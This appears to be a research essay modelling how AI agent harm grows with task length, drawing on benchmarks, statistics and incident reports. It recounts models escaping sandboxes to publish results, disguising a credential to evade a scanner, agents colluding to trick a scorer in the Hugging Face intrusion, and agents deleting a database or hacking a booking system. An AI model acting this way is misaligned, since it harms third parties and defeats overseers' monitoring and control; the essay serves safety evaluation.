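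The evidence that agents forget their instructions is fairly weak. Only 1.2% of the 6,967 mistakes that Rahman's team classified were failures of memory and context. Khanal's group gave agents a notepad that stayed in view throughout the run. This should have helped if forgetting were the main problem, but on long tasks it made no difference or made results worse for each of the 10 models. Jia and colleagues found that "objective drift", in which an agent moves away from its original goal, was equally common with limits of 4 and 10 turns. However, few of these runs lasted longer than 200 steps, and a weekend-long run may take thousands.

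Harder tasks probably explain part of METR's curve. According to the *5 Hypotheses* post, METR avoids long tasks that people could easily split into short ones, so its ten-hour tasks are not simply ten one-hour tasks in a row. They may require more judgement, more specialised knowledge or better planning. A deployed agent's ten-hour job may be 500 similar edits, and METR's data provide little evidence about how the risk grows in a job like that.

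None of these experiments reproduces the weaker human supervision that Anthropic found on more complex tasks in real use. If supervision prevents many harmful acts, β could be higher in deployment than in an experiment that supervises short and long runs equally.

### When failure makes runs long

Failures can lengthen runs, so records of real runs may overstate the danger of length. They can also understate it, since a failing agent may give up early.

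In Rahman's benchmark, failed runs in biological data analysis averaged 12 steps and successful ones 7. In software engineering, failed runs averaged 28 steps and successful ones 36. Sorting these runs by number of steps would suggest that longer runs are more likely to fail in biology and less likely to fail in software. In computer use the averages were similar, at 35 and 31, but the first mistake in a failed run came at about step 12, so nearly two thirds of the average failed run followed that mistake.

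A harmful act can also lengthen a run directly. The agent that deleted the experiment did so to free disk space so it could keep working. If it had stopped when the disk was full, the record would show a shorter, harmless failure.

The turn limits in the two attack experiments and skilled-human time both avoid this problem because neither depends on how the run goes. An operator could also avoid it by recording how long it expects each task to take, then comparing harmful acts by expected time instead of actual running time.

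### What the estimates imply

The table gives the share of harm from the longest 1% of tasks for each estimate of β, assuming that α = 1.5, that severity does not depend on length, and that running time is proportional to the measure of length in each row.

| Evidence | Measure of length | β | Share from the longest 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task failure, constant hazard | Human time | 1 | 22% |
| Task failure, Weibull | Human time | 0.6 | 6% |
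| Work left undone, software | Human time | at most 0.54 | at most 5% |
| Work left undone, documents | Human time | at most 0.03 | 1% |
| Unsafe runs, attacker that adapts | Turns | 0.5 | 5% |
| Unsafe runs, attacker that can't see replies | Turns | 0.3 | 2% |
| Unsafe runs, limits of 4 and 10 turns | Turns | 0.14 | 2% |

The three rows on unsafe runs measure the right kind of event, but with an attacker present and mostly over fewer than 20 turns. The rows based on human time cover much longer tasks but measure failure rather than harm. None of them supports a β above 1, although converting human time to running time could change that.

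The longest 1% of tasks cause half the harm when β+γ is 1.27. If β is 0.5, the severity exponent γ must be at least 0.77 to reach that threshold, which means a task ten times as long must do about six times as much damage when it goes wrong.

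## When damage grows with task length and when it does not

No known public study measures the severity exponent γ for deployed agents. The evidence consists of incidents, many of which occurred in tests, and arguments about how damage builds up.

Existing severity scores may be too coarse to measure how damage grows with task length. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) scores the severity of an agent's violations separately from their frequency. It also leaves safety out of its overall reliability score, because averaging would hide rare catastrophes. But it weights low-severity violations at 0.25 and high-severity ones at 1, so the worst violation counts only four times as much as the mildest. That range is too narrow to capture the growth implied by a γ of 0.77, where average damage rises sixfold for each tenfold increase in task length.

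### How damage could build up

An agent may make a mistake early in a project and build everything else on it. Whoever finds the mistake has to redo most of the project, so the damage is roughly proportional to the project's length and γ is 1. If β is 0.5, β + γ is 1.5, which is above the 1.27 required for long tasks to cause most of the harm.

Wang and colleagues looked for mistakes of this kind in 95 failed runs, in which teams of agents answered questions or wrote programs. The mistake that led to the failure typically occurred about 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, the agents had evidence of the mistake before they failed, but they rarely acted on it and never fully corrected the mistake.

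These findings probably overstate how long mistakes last, because the sample contains only failures, and agents that correct their mistakes often succeed. Claude also did the annotation, and Wang and colleagues have not yet measured how well humans would agree with it. More importantly for γ, none of the 95 runs affected outside systems. The damage was wasted work, which can't cost much more than the project.

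Losses can also accumulate until someone notices an error. If an agent sets the wrong prices in an online shop, the shop might lose 100 dollars an hour until the prices are fixed. If the error is equally likely to start at any moment and nobody checks until the run ends, it lasts for half the run on average, so γ is again 1. If someone checks every hour, the error lasts about half an hour on average in any run much longer than an hour, and γ falls to 0. The weaker supervision that Anthropic found on complex tasks matters most for losses like these and less for the size of a mistaken payment, which may be final before anyone could check it.

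Some harms can't happen in a short run. To break into a company's network, an agent may need to find a way in, then get a password, then reach other machines, and it does little damage if it stops after the first step. In such cases, severity rises in jumps as the task gets longer, so a power law describes it only roughly.

### Publishing after an hour of trying

Persistence can also reveal a weakness that a shorter attempt would miss. OpenAI describes an internal evaluation in which its long-running model had to find a faster way to train a small language model, a task taken from a public contest. OpenAI told the model to post its results only on Slack, the company's chat system, but the contest's instructions asked for results on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model followed the contest's instructions. It spent an hour looking for a way out of its sandbox (the isolated environment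 in which it ran), found one and published its method. Earlier models had given up at this step.

OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen it. Six later record entries cite the method, including one that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 submitted during another company's evaluation.

If OpenAI had stopped the model after 30 minutes, nothing would have left the sandbox. But publishing the method would have done the same damage after a minute as it did after an hour. The extra time therefore raised the chance of a harmful act (β), not its severity (γ). If we instead treat the escape attempt as the harmful act and the publication as its severity, the hour raised γ. The share formula uses only the sum of the two exponents, so either choice works as long as we don't count the hour twice.

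A long run can defeat controls that check one action at a time. In one case, a scanner blocked a model from using a credential to recover other systems' private solutions, so the model disguised the credential to get past the scanner. OpenAI concludes that each step can look acceptable even when nobody would approve the outcome. Counting forbidden actions therefore doesn't capture how the length of the sequence matters.

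### The Hugging Face intrusion

The intrusion into Hugging Face in July 2026 is the clearest case of damage growing over time. It happened during OpenAI's internal cybersecurity tests, with safeguards reduced so the company could measure its models' abilities. A research model that OpenAI did not intend to release carried out most of the intrusion.

For *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined agents' records at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on a hacking benchmark, each meant to work alone. About 1,200 of them used a message board that one agent had improvised, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the benchmark's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it.

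According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents found exposed login credentials on July 10, ran commands on Hugging Face's servers on July 11, and had extensive control in several groups of servers by July 12. Hugging Face, quoted in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, says the agents were inside its systems for roughly two and a half days. OpenAI's technical report says they ran code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Stopping the agents on July 10 would have prevented nearly all of this.

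But two and a half days is the length of the whole intrusion, not of any one agent's task. Wijk and colleagues think the agents together reached milestones that even a very long-lived agent probably could not have reached alone. The attack looked like many brief pieces of work to the victim, Hugging Face, whose *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes thousands of actions from "a swarm of short-lived sandboxes". The agents behind them were not short-lived, since OpenAI says the incident was mainly the work of agents using an extremely large amount of reasoning.

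OpenAI's technical report also compares agents that were allowed different amounts of reasoning. The longer a model could work, the more likely it was to probe its sandbox and eventually join the message board. OpenAI set these limits itself, so this is better evidence than a comparison of runs that happened to become long. However, it is evidence about β. On severity, OpenAI says only that some agents turned to riskier strategies as they used more reasoning, and it does not measure the damage.

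Task difficulty also had a large effect. The benchmark had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. An agent with an impossible task never reaches a natural stopping point, so the impossibility can make a run both long and dangerous.

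According to Greenblatt's summary of the investigation (2026), the agents found a general way to cheat within four hours, then spent days trying to make the cheating look legitimate. That work was unnecessary because OpenAI's scorer never checked whether the results looked legitimate. Activity against Hugging Face fell sharply on July 12, after many runs had ended, including those of all the attack's main coordinators. Wijk and colleagues attribute the fall partly to those runs ending and partly to a lack of useful results, so a limit on running time might have contained some of the damage.

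People's decisions also affected the duration. A monitoring tool had alerted OpenAI to related activity on June 27, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. After the attack on Hugging Face, the agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI did not uncover the activity until an alert on July 19 led to its discovery.

Agents with the same access and time but a different aim could have done more damage, such as destroying data instead of looking for clues about a scorer. Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models. An employee who helped write its technical account told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously.

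Deployed agents normally have safeguards that these agents lacked. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that the instructions and harness of its commercial coding agent could cut the tendency to compromise outside systems to less than 1% of the level seen in the tests. The intrusion is therefore an unreliable guide to how often damage grows over several days in ordinary use, though it is good evidence that this can happen.

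Some people also doubt how AI companies present these events. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told the news agency Anadolu that companies like OpenAI have an interest in hyping what their systems can do. Bruce Schneier, a security expert at Harvard, finds the idea of a publicity stunt harder to believe now that similar behaviour has appeared in other tests, including AISI's. The victim's account also supports the basic facts about Hugging Face.

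### Damage in a single action

In July 2025 a coding agent from Replit deleted a live database while the investor Jason Lemkin was using the agent to build a web application. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent wiped out data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies during a freeze on changes. According to Tom's Hardware, Lemkin discovered the deletion on day 9 of his project, after he had told the agent to change nothing more without explicit permission.

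It is unclear whether the project's length contributed to the deletion. The agent may have lost track of the instruction, and OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions on long runs until it trained them to do better. But although the project was nine days old, Lemkin was away from it for part of that time, and nobody has established how long the run that deleted the database had lasted. An agent can also delete a database in a short run.

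The project's age could also have affected how much there was to delete. Lemkin built the application on Replit and used a database there, so there may have been little to delete on the first day. A short run late in a project can then do more damage than a long one at the start.

An AI-generated summary in OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025) describes permanent data loss, but *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, a post on a Spanish university's blog, describes Replit recovering the data. The second account seems more reliable. If it is correct, restoring the data limited the damage more than a shorter session would have.

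Small everyday tasks can also harm other people. Anadolu describes an Australian man who reportedly asked an agent to get him into a busy Pilates class. The agent hacked the gym's booking system and cancelled another customer's reservation to move him up the waiting list. Rabanser and colleagues mention that OpenAI's Operator agent made a purchase without the user's confirmation, and that a New York City government chatbot gave businesses illegal advice.

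Chatbots did damage only through their answers. A single reply explaining how to make a dangerous toxin might be enough to cause harm, and the severity would depend on what the reader did next. Many people can also receive the same bad answer, which multiplies the damage without making any run longer.

The length of a run may add almost nothing to the damage. The agent that renamed its own account "Alex Turner" did all its damage in two of its 98 actions, and it could take the first of those because it was logged in as an administrator.

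Even a very long run may put little money at risk. Wang and colleagues cite Vending-Bench, a simulation in which agents run a vending business over more than 20 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a language model processes. Every model tested had runs that went badly wrong, for instance because the agent forgot its orders or misread delivery schedules. But if such a business starts with 500 dollars and cannot borrow, the agent can lose only that money and whatever it has earned, so running it ten times as long does not put ten times as much at risk.

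### Splitting a long job

An agent that pays a $50,000 invoice may finish in a minute, but it can send the money to the wrong account in a single action. Another agent might spend a week and 10,000 actions reading published papers, with permission to write only to its own notes. If that restriction holds, the worst it can do is write a misleading summary. Length alone therefore does not make a task dangerous, though it might make a given task more dangerous.

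One test is to split a 100-hour job into a hundred one-hour jobs. If expected harm per run grows as length to the power β+γ, the short jobs together have 100^(1 − β − γ) times the expected harm of the long one. That is the same harm if β+γ is 1, a tenth as much if it is 1.5, and ten times as much if it is 0.5.

That calculation assumes each piece behaves like an ordinary one-hour job, which may be false. The actual effect depends on why the long job was dangerous.

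| Source of the harm | Effect of splitting the job |
|---|---|
| Every action carries the same small risk | None, because the number of actions is the same |
| The job includes one dangerous step, such as publishing | None, because one of the short jobs still includes it |
| Errors build up in the agent's context | Less harm, if each job starts with a clean context |
| Nobody checks the work until the end | Less harm, if someone checks between jobs |
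| The agent leaves passwords or tools for later use | Little or none, if later jobs can find them |

The Hugging Face intrusion illustrates the last row. OpenAI had already divided the work among separate runs in separate sandboxes, but the isolation failed because agents could communicate through the message board. One agent passed its research on cheating to another with a larger budget, which then directed hundreds of others. Some agents with little budget left agreed to risk their own tasks to gather information for the rest. Splitting the work may have made the outcome worse, since a lone agent has no other agents to take such risks for it.

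A fresh context is not always safe either. Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI disclosed another incident in November 2026, in which an agent wrote scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient after its context was reset, but never ran them. OpenAI suspects a side effect of training models to resist malicious instructions, so the reset may not have been the cause. Still, operators who split a job should repeat its restrictions at the start of each part.

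### What a limit on permissions does

A firm limit on what an agent can damage makes γ zero beyond some task length. For example, let a harmful act in a one-minute task cost 10 dollars, and let this cost grow as length to the power 0.8. If permissions cap the loss at C dollars per run, the severity at a length of x minutes is

severity = min(10 · x^0.8, C)

The damage from a harmful act reaches the cap C when the task length is x = (C/10)^(1/0.8) minutes, and stays at C for longer tasks. The table applies this rule with α = 1.5 and β = 0.5.

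| Most that a run can lose | Damage stops growing at | Share of harm from the longest 1% | Total harm, compared with no limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | never | 54% | 100% |
| $2,500 | 1,000 minutes | 43% | 80% |
| $400 | 100 minutes | 33% | 68% |
| $63 | 10 minutes | 12% | 50% |
| $10 | 1 minute | 5% | 20% |

The 400-dollar limit affects only the one run in a thousand that lasts longer than 100 minutes, but it removes about a third of the total harm and brings the longest tasks' share of the harm well below half. Whether long tasks cause most of the harm therefore depends partly on how operators set permissions, so it can differ between two companies that use the same agent for the same work.

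This works only if the limit holds, and an agent that keeps trying may find a way around it. Suppose the limit is 1,000 dollars, but the agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance per hour of getting past it, after which a harmful act costs a million dollars. If the harmful act comes at the end of the run, its average cost is about 1,100 dollars after one hour, 2,000 after ten and 10,900 after a hundred. γ rises from only 0.26 between one hour and ten to 0.74 between ten hours and a hundred.

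If an agent can break a limit given enough time, severity can look almost flat in short runs and then rise steeply in long ones. This is probably the best argument for a high γ, and OpenAI's publishing incident fits it well. Testers should therefore measure how long an agent takes to break a limit, because a sandbox that withstands ten minutes of effort may not withstand an hour.

### Permissions, reversibility and the number of people affected

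Differences in permissions can change the potential damage far more than differences in task length. With γ = 0.77, going from a one-minute task to a week-long one multiplies average damage by about 1,200. Moving an agent from an account that holds 100 dollars to one that holds 10 million multiplies the largest possible direct loss by 100,000. Task length also usually varies much less than from one minute to a week. Anthropic's 99.9th percentile turn was 60 times as long as its median turn, which at the same γ implies only 23 times as much damage.

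Mistakes in setting an agent's permissions can matter more than anything the agent does to extend them. Hindustan Times describes four incidents in which Anthropic's models had internet access by mistake during cybersecurity tests. In one, Claude Opus 4.7 reached a real business with a name similar to its fictional target's, then downloaded user data and deleted records. If the connection had been closed, as intended, the same actions would probably have harmed nobody.

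Long tasks may cause more damage simply because operators give them more access. Suppose a harmful act costs 10,000 dollars if the agent can write to live systems and 100 dollars if it can't. If 10% of one-hour tasks and 60% of ten-hour tasks have such access, a harmful act costs an average of 1,090 dollars in the short tasks and 6,040 dollars in the long ones. That gives a γ of 0.74, even though length has no effect on damage once permissions are fixed.

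This does not change the share formula, but it matters a lot to an operator choosing a safeguard. In this example, stopping every task after an hour would not reduce the damage from a harmful act, but removing write access would cut it by 99%.

An agent's permissions don't fully determine whether its actions can be undone. Two agents with the same right to delete a database can do very different amounts of damage if only one of the databases has a backup. OpenAI could close its model's public submission, but contestants who had seen the method would still know it. Since only a small share of agents' actions appear irreversible, an operator could require approval for those without checking every step of a long run.

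Task length can also affect whether damage can be reversed. If a company keeps backups for seven days, it can undo a deletion that someone notices after a weekend, but not one that goes unnoticed for two weeks.

A mistake can be more severe when it affects more people, however long the run. The gym agent harmed one other customer. In another of Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package that real systems then installed. An operator can't know in advance how many people a mistake will affect, but it can count the customers in a database or the recipients on a mailing list before giving an agent access.

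The kind of work may also predict damage. In *Risks Create a Doubly Jagged Frontier of LLM Productivity Gains*, Chawla, Singh and colleagues had six models rate the added risk from using AI with a human expert on 609 tasks in computer occupations. Of these, 74 were rated high-risk, and about three quarters of those involved cybersecurity. Risk varied widely even within a single occupation. Human experts checked some of the ratings, but the ratings are judgements of chance and severity combined, not recorded losses. They also leave out task length, so they can't show whether it predicts damage better than the kind of work does.

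On the evidence so far, an agent's permissions and the reversibility of its actions look like better predictors of severity than task length. This is mostly because an agent can delete only what it has access to, and deleting a database does less damage if it can be restored. The incidents are weaker evidence, because people reported them for being striking, and nobody knows how many long runs with wide permissions ended without trouble.

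### Data that would decide

For each harmful act, an operator would need to record the loss in dollars, the task's expected length, what the agent could access, whether anyone could undo the damage, how many people it affected and how long it went unnoticed. Researchers could then fit the logarithm of the loss against the logarithm of length, first alone and then with the other factors. If the slope for length fell from 0.7 to nearly zero once they included permissions, the link between length and loss would mostly reflect the wider access agents have on longer tasks.

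A dataset of 500 harmful acts would be enough to estimate the slope of damage against task length to within about 0.2. This assumes that losses at a given length typically vary by a factor of about 20 either way, and that lengths vary as much as in the lognormal fit to Anthropic's turns. Under the same assumptions, the 44 cases in METR's catalogue would give the slope only to within about 0.7, even if METR had recorded each one's dollar loss and task length. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British organisation that tracks reported loss-of-control incidents, counted 11.3 a day in the 30 days to August 7, 2026, according to Hindustan Times. At that rate, 500 incidents would accumulate in about six weeks, though many reports would surely lack the necessary details.

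The fit could still miss the largest losses, because a slope on logarithmic scales mostly reflects typical ones. In the leaky-limit example, 99% of harmful acts in 100-hour runs still cost 1,000 dollars. The fitted slope between one hour and 100 hours would be about 0.01, even though the average loss grows with an exponent of 0.5.

Controlled experiments could examine those rare cases directly by giving agents the same tasks and permissions with different time limits, then recording how often the agents got past a restriction and what they could have damaged afterwards. OpenAI's comparison of reasoning allowances is close to this design, but it counts the agents that joined the message board, not the damage each could have done.

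## How an average benchmark score can understate risk

A benchmark usually reduces an agent's behaviour to one number, such as the share of tasks it completed or the share in which it did something harmful. Even an accurate number can be a poor guide to how much damage the agent will do in real use.

Suppose 1% of the tasks people give an agent are long. In each long task, the agent has a 2% chance of taking an action that causes 1,000 units of harm. In each short task, it has a 0.1% chance of taking an action that causes 1 unit of harm.

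| | Long tasks | Short tasks | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of use | 1% | 99% | 100% |
| Chance of a harmful act | 2% | 0.1% | 0.12% |
| Average cost of a harmful act | 1,000 | 1 | 169 |
| Expected harm per task | 20 | 0.001 | 0.201 |
| Share of all expected harm | 99.5% | 0.5% | 100% |

Only about one task in 840 includes a harmful act, yet long tasks carry over 99% of the expected harm.

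The example assumes that long tasks cause most of the harm, so it can't be evidence that they do. It also assumes that harmful acts in long tasks are 1,000 times as severe as those in short tasks, which is extreme. If long tasks are 100 times as long as short ones, a severity exponent γ of 0.77 would make their harmful acts 35 times as severe. Long tasks would still cause 88% of the harm, and they cause more than half whenever each of their harmful acts does more than about 5 units of harm.

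### The wrong mix of tasks

Suppose testers use only short tasks, which are cheaper to run. However many they run, they will find harmful acts in about 0.1% of them and estimate an expected harm of 0.001 units per task. The true rate of harmful acts is a fifth higher than the measured rate, but the true expected harm per task is 200 times as high. A roughly accurate rate of harmful acts therefore doesn't show that the benchmark has the right mix of tasks.

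Testers can correct the average by measuring harm separately for long tasks and other tasks, then weighting each result by that group's share of deployed use. If long tasks make up 1% of use and cause an average harm of 20, and other tasks average 0.001, the expected harm per task is 0.01 × 20 + 0.99 × 0.001 ≈ 0.201. This requires knowing how common long tasks are in deployment. If they made up 2% of use instead of 1%, expected harm would roughly double, even with the same agent and test results.

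Rabanser and colleagues point out that engineers traditionally define reliability relative to a known distribution of demands on a system, and that AI agents have no such fixed distribution. An agent may encounter web pages, tools and instructions that its designers didn't anticipate. The records of coding agents give a rough picture of the mix of tasks in one kind of work, but that mix changes as people find new uses, so a benchmark result can go out of date even if the model stays the same.

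### Counting every harmful act as one

If the benchmark had the right mix of tasks and an unlimited number of them, testers would measure the rate of 0.12% exactly. They would still miss nearly all of the harm, because the rate counts a loss of 1,000 units the same as a loss of 1.

An average score can make a dangerous change look like an improvement. Suppose an update halves the chance of a harmful act in short tasks and doubles it in long ones. The overall rate of harmful acts falls by a quarter, from 0.119% to 0.090%, but the expected harm doubles, so a company that compared the two versions by rate would choose the more harmful one.

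*Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) reports a similar pattern in a small experiment where attackers hid instructions in material an agent had to read. One defence lowered the share of attacks that succeeded against one model, but more of the remaining attacks reached the highest severity levels. The difference came from a handful of runs and could easily be chance.

Many benchmarks don't count harmful acts. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, ran agents 21,730 times on nine benchmarks and used language models to search some of the records. They found agents taking actions that would be catastrophic in a real product, such as booking flights with the wrong credit card. They say current evaluations rarely detect or penalise such behaviour. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) gives the same warning about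 any benchmark that scores only the outcome.

Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) reviewed 40 safety benchmarks in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* and found that the scores are hard to compare because the benchmarks use different metrics. They also ran twelve models on four benchmarks and found no evidence that the four ranked the models consistently. Navaie argues that the 0.1% of cases that failed are more informative than a score of 99.9%. The worked example supports reading the failures, because one harmful act in six comes from a long task. Someone who read the records of a dozen harmful acts would expect to find two that each caused 1,000 units of harm.

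### The Princeton reliability metrics

The study by Rabanser's group at Princeton University, first released in February 2026, is the most detailed attempt to measure what an average success rate leaves out. It has twelve metrics in four groups:

- Consistency: whether the agent gets the same result, in a similar way and at a similar cost, when it repeats a task.
- Robustness: whether it copes with rephrased instructions, failing tools and changed data formats.
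- Predictability: whether its stated confidence matches how often it succeeds.
- Safety: how often it breaks a rule, and how badly.

Agents with the same average success rate can differ widely in consistency. If an agent succeeds in a share p of its attempts at a task, the formula for consistent outcomes gives its consistency on that task as (2p − 1)². One agent might always solve half of the tasks and never solve the other half, while another succeeds half the time on every task. Both have an average success rate of 50%, but the first has a consistency of 1 and the second 0. An operator could avoid giving the first agent the tasks it fails, but couldn't tell when the second was about to fail.

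Rabanser and colleagues calculate an overall reliability score by averaging consistency, robustness and predictability. They leave safety out because they consider safety violations a "tail phenomenon", which averaging would hide. They recommend treating any decline in safety as a hard limit that better results elsewhere can't offset.

That reasoning is sound, but the separate safety score is still an average. It is 1 minus the product of the share of tasks with a violation and the average severity of violations. That product is the formula for expected harm on a scale from 0 to 1, but the severity weights range only from 0.25 to 1, which is too narrow to reflect large differences in harm. The agent in the worked example would score 0.9996. If it did no harm in long tasks, its expected harm would be 200 times lower, but its score would rise only to 0.9998.

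The conference version of the study covers 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Accuracy rose steadily over that period, but overall reliability improved only slightly. Reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench, a simulation of airline customer service, and close to zero on GAIA, a set of questions that require web searches and work with files. Larger models were often less consistent than smaller ones, perhaps because they have more ways to approach a task.

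However, the newest models broke rules much less often, and most of their violations were mild or moderate. The most common violation was a wrong charge or refund. Better average performance went together with fewer violations in these tests, which counts against the idea that danger grows unnoticed as scores rise. But we can't tell from these tests whether the same is true of long tasks, because each run was limited to five minutes on τ-bench and ten on GAIA.

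### Too few long tasks

Suppose the benchmark in the worked example matches the mix of tasks in real use and weights each harmful act by its cost, but contains only 500 tasks, five of them long. The agent has a 0.98⁵, or 90%, chance of getting through all five long tasks without a harmful act, and a 55% chance of getting through all 500 tasks without one.

If testers do catch a harmful act in a long task, their estimate will be at least ten times too high. One such act causes 1,000 units of harm, which averages 2 units per task across the 500 tasks, while the true average is 0.2. If they catch none, the estimate will be close to zero.

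If each long task has a 2% chance of producing a harmful act, testers need to run 149 long tasks for a 95% chance of seeing at least one such act, because 0.98¹⁴⁹ is just under 0.05. If the benchmark keeps the proportions of real use, with long tasks making up 1% of the total, testers need to run about 14,900 tasks in all. Kapoor and colleagues spent about $40,000 on 21,730 runs, or $1.84 each, so 14,900 runs at that price would cost about $27,000. Long tasks would cost more than $1.84 each, but testers who select them separately need to run only 149.

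Seeing a single harmful act would still give testers only a rough idea of how often such acts occur. To estimate the rate to within about 20%, they would need to see around 100, which would take 5,000 long tasks.

Medical researchers face the same problem when nobody in a drug trial has a particular side effect. If the true chance is p, the chance of seeing no cases among n patients is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the largest p that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result:

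p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* derives this limit for small trials. When n is large, the limit is close to −ln(0.05)/n, or about 3/n, which statisticians call the *rule of three*. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends this approximation for samples larger than 30.

| Tasks, none with a harmful act | Exact upper limit on the chance | Rule of three |
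|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 60% |
| 31 | 9.2% | 9.7% |
| 149 | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 0.6% |

After a clean run of 500 tasks, testers can claim with 95% confidence that fewer than 0.6% of tasks like these include a harmful act. But *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that the rule for calculating this limit also applies to subgroups, such as patients of a certain age. Only five of the 500 tasks are long, so the limit for long tasks is 45%. At 1,000 units per harmful act, the clean run is compatible with an expected harm of 4.5 units per task, averaged over all 500, which is more than 20 times the true figure.

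The rule gives an upper limit on how common an unobserved side effect is, which can be higher than the true rate. In the worked example, the limit of 0.6% is five times the true rate. If a company reports "no harmful acts in 500 tasks", readers will therefore underestimate the risk if they take this to mean zero, and overestimate it if they treat the upper limit as the likely rate.

The limit also assumes that testers would have noticed any harm. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a report of no side effects to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, and how many patients they followed for how long. If testers notice only half of an agent's harmful acts, they need 299 long tasks instead of 149 for the same chance of noticing a harmful act.

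Repeating the same tasks may not help much. Running each of the five long tasks five times gives 25 runs. If every run carries an independent 2% risk, the chance of seeing no harm falls from 90% to 60%. But if the agent always does harm in 2% of long tasks and never in the rest, the chance stays at 90% however often testers repeat the five. The repeated attacks in the *BLINDSPOT* experiment suggest that the actual pattern is between these two cases, with some tasks much riskier than others.

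Testing alone cannot realistically show that a disaster is very rare. Rabanser's group cites an American aviation target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. By the rule of three, demonstrating that rate would require three billion test hours without an accident, or about 340,000 years of flying by one aircraft.

### Heavy tails and the typical average

So far every harmful act in a long task has caused a loss of exactly 1,000 units. Suppose instead that the losses average 1,000 units and follow a Pareto distribution with an exponent of 1.2. The smallest loss is then 167 units and the median is 297.

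In a Pareto distribution with exponent α, the fraction of losses that are smaller than the mean is 1 − ((α − 1)/α)^α. With the exponent used here, it is 88%, so the first harmful act that testers see will probably cause less harm than average and make the agent look safer than it is. *The Skin In The Game Heuristic for Protection Against Tail Events* (2013) gives a fraction above 90% when α is 1.15. For lognormal losses, it gives 69% when σ is 1 and 84% when σ is 2.

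Even a larger sample can understate the damage. Suppose testers run about 5,000 long tasks and record 100 harmful acts. The worst 1% of harmful acts each cause more than about 7,700 units of damage and together account for 46% of the total. There is a 37% chance that the sample includes none of them, in which case it averages about 540 units per harmful act instead of 1,000.

The average score is unbiased in the strict statistical sense, because high and low results balance out over many repeated tests. Samples that include at least one of the worst acts average about 1,260 units. However, a company usually has one set of results, and with a heavy tail its average is more likely to be too low than too high. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) attributes this to the scarcity of extreme events in a typical sample. It gives the example of traders who profit as long as markets stay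 calm, and whose past returns therefore make them look more successful than they are.

Release decisions can turn this tendency into a bias. If a company releases an agent only after it completes a 500-task benchmark with no harmful acts, every agent it releases has a measured harm of zero. In the worked example, each still has an expected harm of 0.2 units per task. Overestimates for other agents don't offset these underestimates, because the company held those agents back.

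Records of war suggest how far a recorded average might fall below the true one. *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (2015) estimates the true average number of deaths by fitting a heavy-tailed distribution with an upper limit. When the data include smaller conflicts, the estimate is almost three times the recorded average, and in one version of the data it is up to 7.5 times as high. These ratios depend on the fitted tail and the assumed limit, so they do not directly measure the error in the recorded average.

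Adding a safety margin to the average does not reliably prevent it from understating risk. *Robust Mean Estimation for Optimization* (2025) proves that if the accepted chance of being too optimistic has to shrink quickly enough as data accumulate, the margin must grow without limit, which makes the estimate useless. This is because a single extreme value can move the average a long way, and such values are much more common when the distribution has a heavy tail.

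Samples also tend to understate the share of total losses that comes from the worst ones, and Taleb and Douady note that the measured share rises as samples grow. As an operator records more incidents, harm could therefore appear to become more concentrated even if its agents have not changed.

### Lengths that the tests leave out

No statistical method can correct for tasks that a benchmark doesn't contain. METR's task suite covers a wide range of lengths but has few tasks at the long end of that range.

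The original suite in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) combined two task collections, RE-Bench and HCAST, with 66 new shorter tasks. The tasks took skilled people between one second and 16 hours. All of them involved software engineering or research, according to METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025). In January 2026, METR enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228, and the number that take eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31 (METR, 2026). As of May 2026, only five of the 228 tasks took 16 hours or more.

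METR built this suite to measure ability, not harm. Even if an agent completed the suite's five longest tasks without a harmful act, the chance of a harmful act on a similar task could still be as high as 45%. If it completed all 31 tasks of eight hours or more without one, the upper limit would be about 9%. A weekend-long project may require more work than any of these tasks, and it may involve colleagues and customers who are not part of a self-contained test.

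Measuring high reliability requires many more tasks. Thomas Kwa, who worked on METR's time-horizon paper, estimates that finding the task length at which a model succeeds 99% of the time would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of length. This agrees with the rule of three, by which 300 successes in a row put the chance of failure below about 1% with 95% confidence. If each band covers a doubling of length, ten bands span one minute to 17 hours, so the suite would need 3,000 tasks instead of 228. Showing that harmful acts occur in fewer than one task in 1,000 would take ten times as many.

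Kwa adds that far fewer than 1% of those tasks must be faulty. If errors in the test made 2% impossible to pass, even a perfect agent would succeed only 98% of the time at every task length, and its 99% horizon would be measured as zero. The tasks also have to be diverse, because 300 similar ones might not include the kind that causes trouble.

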